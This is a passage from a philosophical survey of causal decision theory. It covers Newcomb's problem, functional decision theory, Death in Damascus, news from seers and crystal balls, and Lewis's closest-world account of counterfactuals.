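Spohn draws Newcomb's problem the same way, with arrows from the decision to the act and to the prediction. Ellery Eells had instead drawn an unknown factor influencing both the prediction and the agent's intention. On Eells's graph, an agent who knows her own intention learns nothing more about the unknown factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn's graph, in which the decision is the common cause, resembles a version of the smoking case where the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that bypasses smoking. Spohn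 thinks a rational person in that case would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

To connect this with ordinary CDT, Spohn removes the decision node again. Removing a common cause from a graph leaves its two effects correlated, so an arrow between them has to represent the correlation. The arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. Intervening on the act would then delete the arrow, because it runs into the act, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, so it survives the intervention. For him, the arrow only represents the correlation left by the missing decision, not an influence of the act on the past. He argues that it shouldn't matter whether a side effect of the decision comes before or after the act. If the prediction matches the decision 99% of the time, do(one-box)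 then has an expected payoff of 990,000, and do(two-box) has an expected payoff of 11,000.

Reversing the arrow amounts to setting the decision, and these are the scores for doing so. The argument therefore needs the decision to come before the prediction, but in the usual story the agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this only by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

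It does look weak. If deliberation only reveals a commitment she already had, it is unclear what she is now deciding. If she instead makes up her mind in front of the boxes, her decision comes too late to have caused the prediction. A defender of two-boxing can agree that an early decision to take one box would have made the agent richer, as an early decision to drink would in the toxin puzzle, and still deny that this helps an agent who did not make one.

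### Setting the output of the procedure

The timing would not matter if the agent could set something that has no date. Yudkowsky proposes setting the output of an abstract computation. He first argues that causal graphs need nodes for such outputs, whatever one thinks about choice.

Suppose two calculators from the same factory, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are each about to work out 678 × 987. You have inspected every circuit in both. You know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but not which, so you give each a credence of 0.5. An ordinary causal graph links the two displays only through their shared origin, and you already know the state it left them in. The causal Markov condition then implies that the displays are independent, so you should expect them to disagree half the time. But you would be almost certain that they will agree. The graph can represent this correlation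 if you add a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display.

A causal decision theorist can accept the new node as one more node upstream of the act, and remove the arrow from it to the act as she removes the others. Yudkowsky acknowledges that one can use these graphs without adopting his timeless decision theory. In that theory, the agent should also treat her choice as the output of the computation she is carrying out, and choose the output with the best expected result.

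Yudkowsky and Soares develop this into functional decision theory (FDT). Their formulas for CDT and FDT differ mainly in the node that the agent sets (the notation here is slightly simplified):

- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | ...) is the expected value of the outcome. P is the agent's credence function, G is her graph, and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the graph that stands for what her procedure outputs when it gets exactly these inputs. She can include the node without knowing its value, just as you can include a node for 678 × 987. (Observations also work differently in the two theories, which matters if the boxes are transparent.)

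In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent called Fiona follows FDT. She sets the output of her decision procedure, again gets scores of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to evaluate two-boxing, Fiona has to suppose that her procedure outputs two-boxing, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. This is their answer to the objection that she knows she will take one box, is therefore 99% sure that the million is there, and so may as well take the other box too. They say that someone who reasons this way changes the act while leaving the procedure alone.

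FDT also distinguishes the lesion from the predictor, because a predictor models the agent's procedure and a lesion doesn't. Changing the procedure's output changes the prediction but not the agent's chance of having the lesion, so Fiona takes one box and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by noting that an agent who follows CDT would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. A defender of CDT can explain this more simply by saying that a commitment to one-box would cause a good prediction, while a commitment not to smoke wouldn't remove a lesion.

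Under FDT, therefore, an accurate prediction is not enough to justify one-boxing, because it also matters how the oracle makes the prediction. A commenter on Salamon's post imagines an oracle that looks only at a coloured dot on each person's forehead. Everyone with a red dot so far has had a brain disorder that makes them answer "one box" to every question, while everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and taken both boxes. The commenter concludes that all three kinds of agent would take both boxes, since nobody's reasoning affects the colour of the dot.

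### A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

The case for setting the procedure seems strongest when the agent faces a copy of herself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes two identical deterministic agents who each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other is identical and cares only about her own payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
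|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Neither agent's move causes the other's. If an agent who follows CDT has credence p that the copy will cooperate, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. So she defects, her copy does the same, and each gets 1. If she instead sets the output of the program they share, both moves change together, so cooperating gets her 2 and defecting gets her 1.

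An agent who sets the node for her inner state may cooperate or defect, depending on how the other agent came to be like her. Salamon points out that such an "innards agent" cooperates only if her inner state physically causes the other agent to cooperate. If the other agent is a copy made by scanning her as she is now, an arrow runs from her inner state to the copy's move, and she cooperates. If both agents came off the same production line, there is no such arrow, and she defects.

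When an opponent is only similar to the agent, whether cooperating is better depends on how often their moves match. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Setting the output then gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the moves match more than 75% of the time.

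With exact copies, the causal calculation uses two outcomes that can't occur as described, because a deterministic program can't give different outputs for the same input. The agent gives weight 1 − p to the copy defecting when she evaluates cooperating, and weight p to the copy cooperating when she evaluates defecting. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT neglects a logical constraint. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the supposition to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

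Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when you consider what would happen if you took one box, you consider a situation in which your decision procedure outputs one-boxing. He denies that CDT requires you to imagine that the procedure outputs two-boxing and you take one box anyway.

The same reply can be given for the copies. It is not contradictory for one agent to cooperate while another defects, unless both are running the same program on the same input without a fault. So when the agent supposes that she cooperates and holds the copy's move fixed, she can give up the assumption that the two are still exactly alike. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that fits this supposition, in which you can rewrite one agent's code after the copying but before the moves. They accept that you should make that agent defect, and that CDT gets this right.

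This reply removes the contradiction, but the agent now evaluates her options by imagining that she is not an exact copy, when she is certain that she is. A causal decision theorist will say that being a copy is part of the background to her choice and gives her no influence over the other agent. Critics think being a copy is the most important fact about her situation.

### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

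FDT keeps the two copies alike, but the agent may then have to suppose that her procedure gives an output it cannot give. A procedure's output for a given input is mathematically fixed, so if hers outputs cooperation, it cannot output defection for that input. A counterfactual with a logically impossible if-clause is called a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula works only with a graph that already shows what else would change if the output changed.

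Soares and Fallenstein tried to do without such a graph by searching for proofs. Their algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an act such that standard arithmetic proves "if the agent's program returns this act, this outcome follows", and it returns the first such act it finds. In the copies' dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to a payoff of 3, but then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it returns cooperation.

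The method can fail in simple cases. Suppose someone uses the algorithm to find the best act for an agent whose program always returns Low. The agent has three available acts, High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return Medium, and in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false. So one can also prove that if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm checks Medium before High, it selects Medium as the best act. Soares and Fallenstein report that this can't happen when the program being evaluated is the algorithm itself, but they doubt that the approach is right in general.

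Schwarz adds that when mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, they do it to derive a contradiction. If the agent's suppositions worked like that, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

Her credences under such a supposition would also violate the laws of probability. She would presumably be certain of the supposition while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed, for example whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one.

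Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that timeless agents imagine impossible worlds too, but he says a causal agent imagines worlds she can already see are impossible, whereas a timeless agent doesn't yet know which of her options are mathematically impossible.

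This helps only while the agent doesn't know her own output. Fiona is supposed to be almost certain that she will take one box. Yudkowsky thinks the slightest chance that further thought will change her mind is enough, but an agent who could prove what her procedure outputs would not have even that chance. She would be like someone who knows that 678 × 987 is 669,186 and has to say what else would be true if it were 669,168.

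Schwarz asks why FDT's agent has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is a contingent matter and close to setting the disposition. This supposition gives FDT's answer if the oracle examined her. It doesn't give that answer if the oracle only worked through her method, or if she is facing a copy from the same production line, because neither the oracle's prediction nor the copy's choice depends on what she in particular is like. Only cases like these need the impossible supposition.

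Intervening on the decision procedure can also change the choices of other people who follow the same procedure. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT). If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. If he instead evaluates his options by setting only his own disposition or act, his father's choice is held fixed, and he chooses to remain childless.

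## What to do with information you already have about the prediction or the outcome

In the earlier calculations, the agent took her starting credences from figures about a whole population. By the time she is standing in front of the boxes, she usually knows more. She can tell which choice she is leaning towards. In some versions of the problem she can see into the box, and in stranger ones she has news of the outcome. She has to combine this information with the intervention on her act. She could condition on the information and then set the act, or set the act and then condition.

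Under standard CDT she conditions on her information first, because her credences should already reflect all her evidence when she starts comparing acts. The order usually makes no difference. It can matter only when her act influences what the information is about. Otherwise, supposing a different act never turns a possibility where the information is true into one where it is false, so she can rule out the possibilities that the information excludes before or after she sets the act. Gallow proves this for causal graphs in general in *Decision and foreknowledge*.

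### Leaning towards an act

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own leaning is evidence about the prediction. If p is her credence that she will one-box, and the oracle is right 99% of the time about each act, then her credence in the million is

m = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

She calculates m before she removes any arrows. The value of m rises as she leans towards one box, but at any given moment she uses the same m to score both acts. At p = 0.9, one-boxing scores $892,000 and two-boxing scores $893,000. At p = 0.1, the scores are $108,000 and $109,000. Two-boxing scores $1,000 more for any value of m.

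The formula for m applies only if the predictor is reliable about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem, that a predictor could easily be right 90% of the time because almost everyone would take both boxes. If the predictor always predicted two-boxing, the agent's leaning would be no evidence about what is in the box.

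### Death in Damascus

Leaning can change the verdict when each act is better in a different state. The standard example is Death in Damascus, from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. In Gallow's version, an agent must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has already predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there. Suppose she values surviving at 10 and meeting Death at 0, and Death's predictions are always right.

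Going to Aleppo saves her if Death is in Damascus, and her credence in that equals her credence that she will go to Damascus. The scores are therefore

- Aleppo: 10 × (1 − Cr(Aleppo))
- Damascus: 10 × (1 − Cr(Damascus))

(If Death is right only 99% of the time, Aleppo scores 9.9 − 9.8 × Cr(Aleppo), which is nearly the same.)

If she is 90% sure that she will go to Aleppo, CDT scores Aleppo 1 and Damascus 9, so she should go to Damascus. If she takes this advice and becomes 90% sure of Damascus, the scores swap and she should go to Aleppo. EDT scores both cities 0 whatever she expects, because going to either is conclusive evidence that Death is there. CDT's score of 9 for Damascus comes entirely from a prediction-contradicting case that she is certain won't happen, in which Death waits in Aleppo and she goes to Damascus.

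Gallow thinks CDT's advice shouldn't depend on what the agent expects to do, because a permissible act shouldn't become impermissible when someone chooses it. But he also thinks CDT is partly right. If you watched a friend set off for Aleppo, knowing that Death was there, you would think that going to Damascus would save her life, even though you knew she wouldn't go there. He thinks the choice seems not to matter because she can't change her belief that she will meet Death, which is easy to confuse with being unable to avoid him.

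He pairs this with a case in which a fairy godmother leaves cake in the city she predicts the agent will visit. Each city's score then rises with the agent's credence that she will go there, so the agent should go to whichever city she expects to visit.

### Deliberation as an algorithm

If the scores depend on what the agent expects to do, and her expectations should respond to the scores, she can't settle the matter in one calculation. Brian Skyrms proposed in 1990 that she keep recalculating until her credences stop moving. (Fusco uses this approach to answer an argument of Adam Elga's about laws of nature.) One of Skyrms's rules, adapted from a function that John Nash used in game theory, works like this:

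1. Start with a credence in each act.
2. Use these credences to find the probability of each state, and score each act in the usual CDT way.
3. Average the scores, weighting each by the credence in that act. This is the value of the status quo, meaning the agent's present state of indecision.
4. Find each act's excess, which is the amount by which its score beats the average, or zero if it doesn't.
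5. Set the new credence in each act to (k × old credence + excess) / (k + total excess), where k is a positive number that measures how cautiously she revises.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat until nothing changes.

When the agent is 90% sure of Aleppo and k = 10, Aleppo scores 1, Damascus scores 9, and the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Damascus has an excess of 7.2 and Aleppo has none, so her new credence in Aleppo is 9 / 17.2, or about 0.52. On the next round, Aleppo scores 4.77, Damascus scores 5.23, and the average is 4.99. Her credence in Aleppo falls to about 0.51 and keeps approaching one half, where both cities score 5. If she were less cautious, with k = 1, the first step would take her credence from 0.9 to 0.11, and she would keep swinging between the two cities.

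In Newcomb's problem the same procedure leads to certainty. Two-boxing beats the average by 1,000p, so with k = 1,000 an agent who starts at p = 1/2 moves to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5, towards zero. Her score for two-boxing drops from 501,000 to about 338,000 and then to 256,000 as she becomes more confident that the box is empty.

The procedure gives an undecided traveller a stable state of mind, but it is less clear what she should do next. CDT permits either city when her probability of going to each is one half. Once she sets out for one, she will again be nearly certain of her destination, and the other city will score far higher on CDT.

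### Seeing into the box

Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor, a demon, is very reliable but fallible. Suppose you see the million.

The earlier population, in which the predictor reads dispositions perfectly and 1% of people act against theirs, shows what CDT holds fixed. This assumes that looking into the box doesn't change how people act. Before you look, the probability that the million is there and you one-box is 0.495, and the probability that it is there and you two-box is 0.005. Seeing the million rules out the other possibilities, so these become 0.99 and 0.01. If you then set the act with do(two-box), the million is still there, the prediction is still that you one-box, and you still have the disposition it was based on. You give up only your 99% expectation that you will act on that disposition, so the probability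 that you two-box against the prediction rises from 0.01 to 1. The scores are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both.

If you see an empty box instead, you get nothing by one-boxing and 1,000 by two-boxing. Either way, you should take both boxes. The same is true under EDT, because once you are certain of the contents, neither act is evidence about them.

An agent who follows FDT treats seeing the million as part of the input to her decision procedure and doesn't condition on it before she compares her options. She evaluates the two outputs just as she would if the box were opaque, so she takes one box and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see.

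Schwarz finds this hard to accept and gives blackmail as an example. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen to you again, so refusing would not deter anyone. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

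Under CDT, you can have clear evidence of what the demon predicted and still have good reason to do the opposite. This is easy to understand if the demon is fallible, because it is just a case where the demon predicted wrongly.

### News caused by the outcome

The order of conditioning and intervening matters when the information comes from the future. Gallow calls a belief about the future foreknowledge when the events it is about cause it. A seer's report can give an agent foreknowledge because later events cause the report. The game-show oracle, by contrast, predicted the agent's act from what she was like yesterday.

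In Gallow's main example, there are two gifts under the Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on one of the gifts, and where you put it doesn't affect who opens which gift. The seer tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. You want the toy and don't care about the sticker.

Before the news, you think that Santa was equally likely to give the toy to either of you and that you are equally likely to put the sticker on either gift. The last two columns show the result of supposing that you put the sticker on your own gift.

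| Toy in | Sticker on | Before the news | After the news | News, then do(yours) | do(yours), then news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your gift | Your gift | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Your gift | Sister's gift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sister's gift | Your gift | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sister's gift | Sister's gift | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If you condition on the news first, you give probability one half to having the toy with the sticker on your gift, and one half to having the coal with the sticker on your sister's. You then suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift. You hold fixed what Santa did, so if you had the coal, you still have it. Your chance of having the toy is therefore one half, and it is the same if you suppose that you put the sticker on your sister's gift. If getting the toy is worth 1, both acts score 0.5.

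Intervening first, by supposing that the sticker is on your own gift, leaves Santa's choice at even odds. Conditioning on the news then rules out coal in the gift with the sticker, so you are certain to get the toy, and the score is 1. If you instead suppose that the sticker is on your sister's gift, you are certain to get the coal, and the score is 0.

The two orders give different results because moving the sticker can make the news false. If you condition first, half the weight goes to a possibility in which the seer was wrong, much as CDT gives weight to a failed prediction in Newcomb's problem. Conditioning last removes that possibility.

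In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock extends the interventionist approach to crystal balls and time travellers. Gallow describes him as intervening first and then conditioning on the news, as does Stern in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Hitchcock therefore advises putting the sticker on your own gift. Stern explains that conditioning first would use credences that describe what happens when nobody intervenes, whereas on this view an agent intervenes by choosing.

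Gallow defends the standard order by comparing the sticker with an ordinary prediction case. You may take either the left box or the right box. Both contain $100 if someone predicted that you would take the left box, and both contain $10 if they predicted that you would take the right box. You are certain that the prediction is accurate. Under EDT, taking the left box is worth $90 more than taking the right box, so you should be willing to pay almost $90 to take it. Under CDT, the two choices have the same score, because you will get the same amount whichever box you take. Gallow argues that a causal decision theorist who accepts this should also be indifferent about the sticker, because in both cases you control what you will believe about the prize but not the prize itself.

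Gallow also imagines that your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own gift, and that you can see inside both gifts. If hers contains the toy, she would still have it without paying, and if it contains the coal, paying won't change that.

This argument has some force, but it relies on the same kind of supposition as the original calculation. If you can see that your sister has the toy, and you trust the seer, then you already know that she will put the sticker on her own gift. To think that she would have kept the toy if she had put the sticker on yours, you have to imagine that the seer was wrong. An evidential decision theorist will object to an onlooker imagining this just as much as to the person choosing.

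The example also counts against Glymour and Meek's claim that the two camps disagree only about whether choices are interventions. Suppose everyone agrees that you intervene when you place the sticker. Once you have heard from the seer, putting it on your own gift is still excellent news, and it still does nothing to get you the toy. Gallow concludes that the two camps would still disagree about what counts as a reason even if they agreed about the nature of choice.

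### Price's case for acting on the news

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that causal decision theorists can't treat news from the future as irrelevant without contradicting what they accept about chance. In his example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Satan, who can see the future, adds that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails about 99% of the time. Based on the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25, but based on Satan's information, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50.

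Lewis held that reliable information about how a coin will land should override what you know about its chances, so it seems that he should bet on tails. But Price points out that if you can also decline to bet, Satan's information is about how the coin lands given that you bet. Lewis insisted that CDT must use unconditional credences, because conditional ones bring back the evidence CDT is meant to exclude. According to Price, the only unconditional credence available is one half, and with that credence CDT recommends heads.

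A causal decision theorist has a good answer, based on how leaning toward an act changes your credences. If b is your credence that you will bet, your unconditional credence in tails is 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b), or 0.5 + 0.49b. Tails is the better bet once b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free and either side beats declining, you should soon be nearly certain that you will bet, and therefore nearly certain of tails.

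This answer works only if you hold fixed how the coin will land, not just its chance of landing heads. Gallow argues for doing so with a simpler bet, which costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. A seer tells you it will land tails. If you hold fixed only the 50% chance, betting has an expected gain of $25 whatever the seer says. If you hold fixed how the coin lands, which your bet doesn't influence, betting loses $50, so you should refuse.

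Price designed a harder version to resemble Newcomb's problem. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000 now. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails in 99% of the cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99% of the cases where they take both. Leaning toward one act doesn't help here, because it changes your credence that the box will contain the million equally for both acts. CDT still recommends taking the extra $1,000.

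Price thinks you should leave the $1,000, both here and in Newcomb's problem. He proposes that we understand causal dependence through its role in guiding choice. On this view, an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert deliberator would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. Choosing one box then makes tails more likely, so CDT and EDT agree. Price allows that someone may keep the ordinary notion of causation, but thinks they should then accept exceptions to CDT, as Lewis accepted exceptions to the rule that credences follow chances.

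The comparison with chance does not establish Price's conclusion. Someone who lets a seer's news override the chance of tails is changing her credence in tails, which a causal decision theorist can also do. It doesn't follow that she should treat her act as a way of getting tails. Price can still ask why she should care about causal influence when it diverges from the evidence, and Lewis called the wider dispute deadlocked. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) reply to Price that foreknowledge does not resolve the deadlock. Each side can make the other's choice look absurd, but Bourne and Caddick Bourne hold that this doesn't make the choice irrational.

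### Setting the news as well as the act

Stern accepts much of Hitchcock's approach but rejects the order of its steps, using an example from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight and break down its front door if it is still standing. Your crystal ball, which is never wrong, shows your front door lying on the ground tomorrow. The question is whether you should kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little.

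Suppose that only you or the burglar could knock the door down. If you set the act to kicking and then condition on the fallen door, the probability of a burglary is 1 in 1,000, because your kick explains the damage. If you set the act to leaving the door alone instead, a burglary is certain. Hitchcock's order therefore favours kicking, although kicking doesn't affect which house the burglar chooses.

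In causal graph terms, the fallen door is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Learning that a common effect has occurred makes its causes evidence about each other, even if they were independent before. Removing the arrows into the act doesn't eliminate this correlation, because it comes through an arrow that leaves the act.

Stern treats the news as a second intervention. You set your act and set the door to "down", which removes the arrows into the door from both your kick and the burglar. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not you kick, so you should not hurt your foot by kicking. If you add a node for whether the sticker and the toy match and set it to "yes", the same method makes the sticker irrelevant to who has the toy.

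To justify this, Stern appeals to Frank Ramsey's 1929 idea that a deliberating agent should regard her choice as irrelevant to whatever she already takes as settled. Stern doesn't think you should believe that something other than you or the burglar will bring down the door. You only set aside the other possibilities while you decide.

The method is useful in ordinary life. Suppose a medical study contains a causal graph in which smoking blackens the lungs and black lungs cause cancer, while a gene also blackens the lungs but protects against cancer. You learn that your lungs are already black and will stay that way. The graph has a node only for the later state of the lungs, so you have to enter the information there. If you condition on that node after setting your act, not smoking becomes evidence that you have the protective gene, which looks like a reason not to smoke. If you set the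 node instead, not smoking is no longer evidence that you have the gene.

But setting the node also discards some useful evidence. Suppose you could move your valuables to a friend's house for $100 instead of kicking the door, and that they are worth $10,000. If you have no intention of kicking, a fallen door is strong evidence that the burglar is coming, and you should move them. On Stern's method, the chance of a burglary goes back to 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is only $10, less than the cost of moving them. Conditioning first avoids this problem because it lets the news raise your credence in a burglary, then holds that credence fixed across all your options.

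### When the act influences what you foresee

The sticker affects nothing the agent cares about, and the kick causes only a sore foot. Lewis was troubled by cases where the act does influence the outcome the seer describes. In one, a pauper must fight tomorrow and could spend his life's savings on armour. In Gallow's version, his chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without. The seer tells him that he will survive, but not whether he will be wearing armour.

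Say his life is worth 10 to him and his savings 1. If he supposes each act and then conditions on surviving, buying armour scores 10 and not buying scores 11, so he should save his money. He gets the same scores if he instead sets his survival as a second intervention.

Conditioning first is more complicated, because what the news implies about the armour depends on what he is going to do. If he is going to buy it, then he survives in armour, and without it he would probably have died. Not buying is then worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he isn't going to buy it, he survives without it, and buying it would have cost him his savings and exposed him to a 10% risk of death, for a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With c as his credence that he will buy, the scores are

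- buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c
- not buying: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

He should buy if c is above 0.2 and save his money if it is below. CDT recommends whichever act he firmly expects to do, as with the cake.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote a 1982 letter in which Lewis wrote that there were "excellent reasons both ways". He didn't think that the appeal of saving the money was just the old temptation to one-box. They point out that the pauper who saves his money ends up with both his life and his savings, while a one-boxer always leaves $1,000 behind.

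Gallow accepts the CDT scores but not the idea that what is rational should depend on c. His argument against holding the news fixed is clearest when nothing is uncertain. Suppose you can take $1 or $100, and a seer tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you suppose this fact together with each act, as Stern's method requires, taking the $1 scores as highly as taking the $100. If you first suppose that you take the $1, you can't then condition on the news, because it is now impossible. Only the standard order, conditioning on the news and then supposing the act, gives the obvious scores of 1 and 100.

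It also gives those scores if the seer says that you will take the $1. Gallow compares this to knowing that you will sleep in and miss an important meeting. You can't excuse staying in bed by saying that getting up is pointless because you will miss the meeting anyway. You only know that you will miss it because you know that you will stay in bed, and you would no longer know this if you got up.

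## How to evaluate an act with counterfactual conditionals

Causal decision theorists could argue for taking both boxes before anyone drew Newcomb's problem as a graph. They asked directly what would happen if the agent did each act. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned Stalnaker's suggestion of 1972 into a rule for scoring acts:

U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

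Here "A □→ O" stands for the counterfactual "if A were done, O would result". EDT's formula has Cr(O | A) in the same place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper called the evidential score an act's "value", because it measures how welcome the news of the act would be. They called the counterfactual score its "utility", which measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

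The undecided agent again faces an oracle that is right 99% of the time. Nothing she does now affects yesterday's prediction, so "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the million is in the box, whichever act she chooses. She has credence 0.5 that it is. "If I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true in the same circumstances, so she also has credence 0.5 in that. One-boxing therefore scores 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, as on the graph.

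But the derivation assumes that if her act doesn't affect the prediction, the prediction would have been the same whichever act she chose. Someone who rejects this can put different credences into the formula and take one box. Gibbard and Harper's argument therefore needs an account of what makes a counterfactual true.

### Closest worlds and small miracles

In 1968 Stalnaker proposed that a counterfactual is true if its main clause is true in the closest possible world where its if-clause is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the closest is the one most like the actual world. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) defends a version that allows worlds to be equally close, and tries to say what kind of likeness matters.

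Kit Fine raised a problem for evaluating counterfactuals by how similar other worlds are to ours. Suppose President Nixon had a working button that would launch a nuclear war. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he pressed it and the signal failed would be far more similar to ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replies that we shouldn't rely on our offhand judgements of similarity. He starts from counterfactuals we accept and looks for a kind of similarity that makes them true.

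He assumes deterministic laws, under which two worlds that both obey the laws are alike at all times or at none. Nixon presses the button in each of these worlds:

| World | Before the press | After the press | Breaches of our laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exactly like ours until just before | Holocaust | One small breach, such as a few extra neurons firing |
| B | Different from ours as far back as you go | Different from ours | None |
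| C | Exactly like ours until just before | The signal fails, but fingerprints and memories remain | Two small breaches |
| D | Exactly like ours until just before | The signal fails and every trace disappears | One small breach and one enormous one |

The counterfactual about the holocaust is true only if world A is the closest. Lewis gets this result by ranking the criteria for closeness. The most important is to avoid large, widespread breaches of law, which excludes D. The second is to maximize the region that matches our world perfectly, which excludes B. The third is to avoid small breaches, which excludes C, because its second breach achieves only an approximate match, and approximate likeness counts for little or nothing.

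Lewis calls an event that violates our laws of nature a miracle, though it doesn't violate the laws of the world where it happens. The miracle comes slightly before the act to avoid an abrupt jump. For example, if someone had struck a match at noon, the match would already have been moving towards the box a moment earlier.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is going to take both boxes, and the opaque box is empty. In the closest world where she takes only the opaque box, her character, the oracle's prediction and the contents of the box are the same as in the actual world. Then a small violation of the actual laws of nature (a "miracle") makes a few of her neurons fire differently, and she takes only the opaque box and gets nothing. A miracle could instead have made her a one-boxer before the oracle examined her, but that world is less close because it diverges from the actual world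 at least a day earlier and still violates a law.

Lewis ranks worlds without referring to the direction of time. He thinks the past stays fixed because one small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, while making it match ours again would take many, to remove all traces of the divergence. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga argues that this is often false, because the physics of irreversible processes allows a world with a different past to match our future after one small miracle.

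Causal decision theorists can fall back on a rule that Lewis considered, which requires the closest worlds to match the actual past until shortly before the time of the if-clause and to obey our laws afterwards. Lewis rejected it as a general theory, partly because it doesn't cover suppositions without a date, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". That objection doesn't matter here, because acts have dates. His other objection was that the rule excludes time travel and precognition from the start, which does matter for agents who get news from the future. Anyone who adopts the rule also has to assume that the past stays fixed, which Lewis hoped to explain.

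### How a miracle differs from a removed arrow

Both methods keep the agent's disposition and the prediction fixed but break the link between her disposition and her act. Removing an arrow is a step in a calculation, but a miracle is an event in a complete world and takes time. If the oracle scans the agent's brain half a second before she reaches for a box, the scan might fall within the short transition that leads to the act, and Lewis allows that there may be no definite answer about how that transition would go. On a graph, the prediction stays fixed however recent it is, if the act doesn't cause it.

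The graph method also removes the arrow for every option, including the one the agent is about to choose. On Lewis's account, the alternatives require a miracle, but the act she actually does doesn't, because the closest world where she does it is the actual world.

Lewis's method therefore changes the laws, which the graph leaves out. As *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* points out, if the agent did otherwise in a deterministic world, an actual law would not hold, although her act would not cause this. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* presents the alternative of keeping the laws and accepting a past that differs at every earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, breaking a law does not affect the scores, because none of the money depends on whether the laws hold.

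### Imaging

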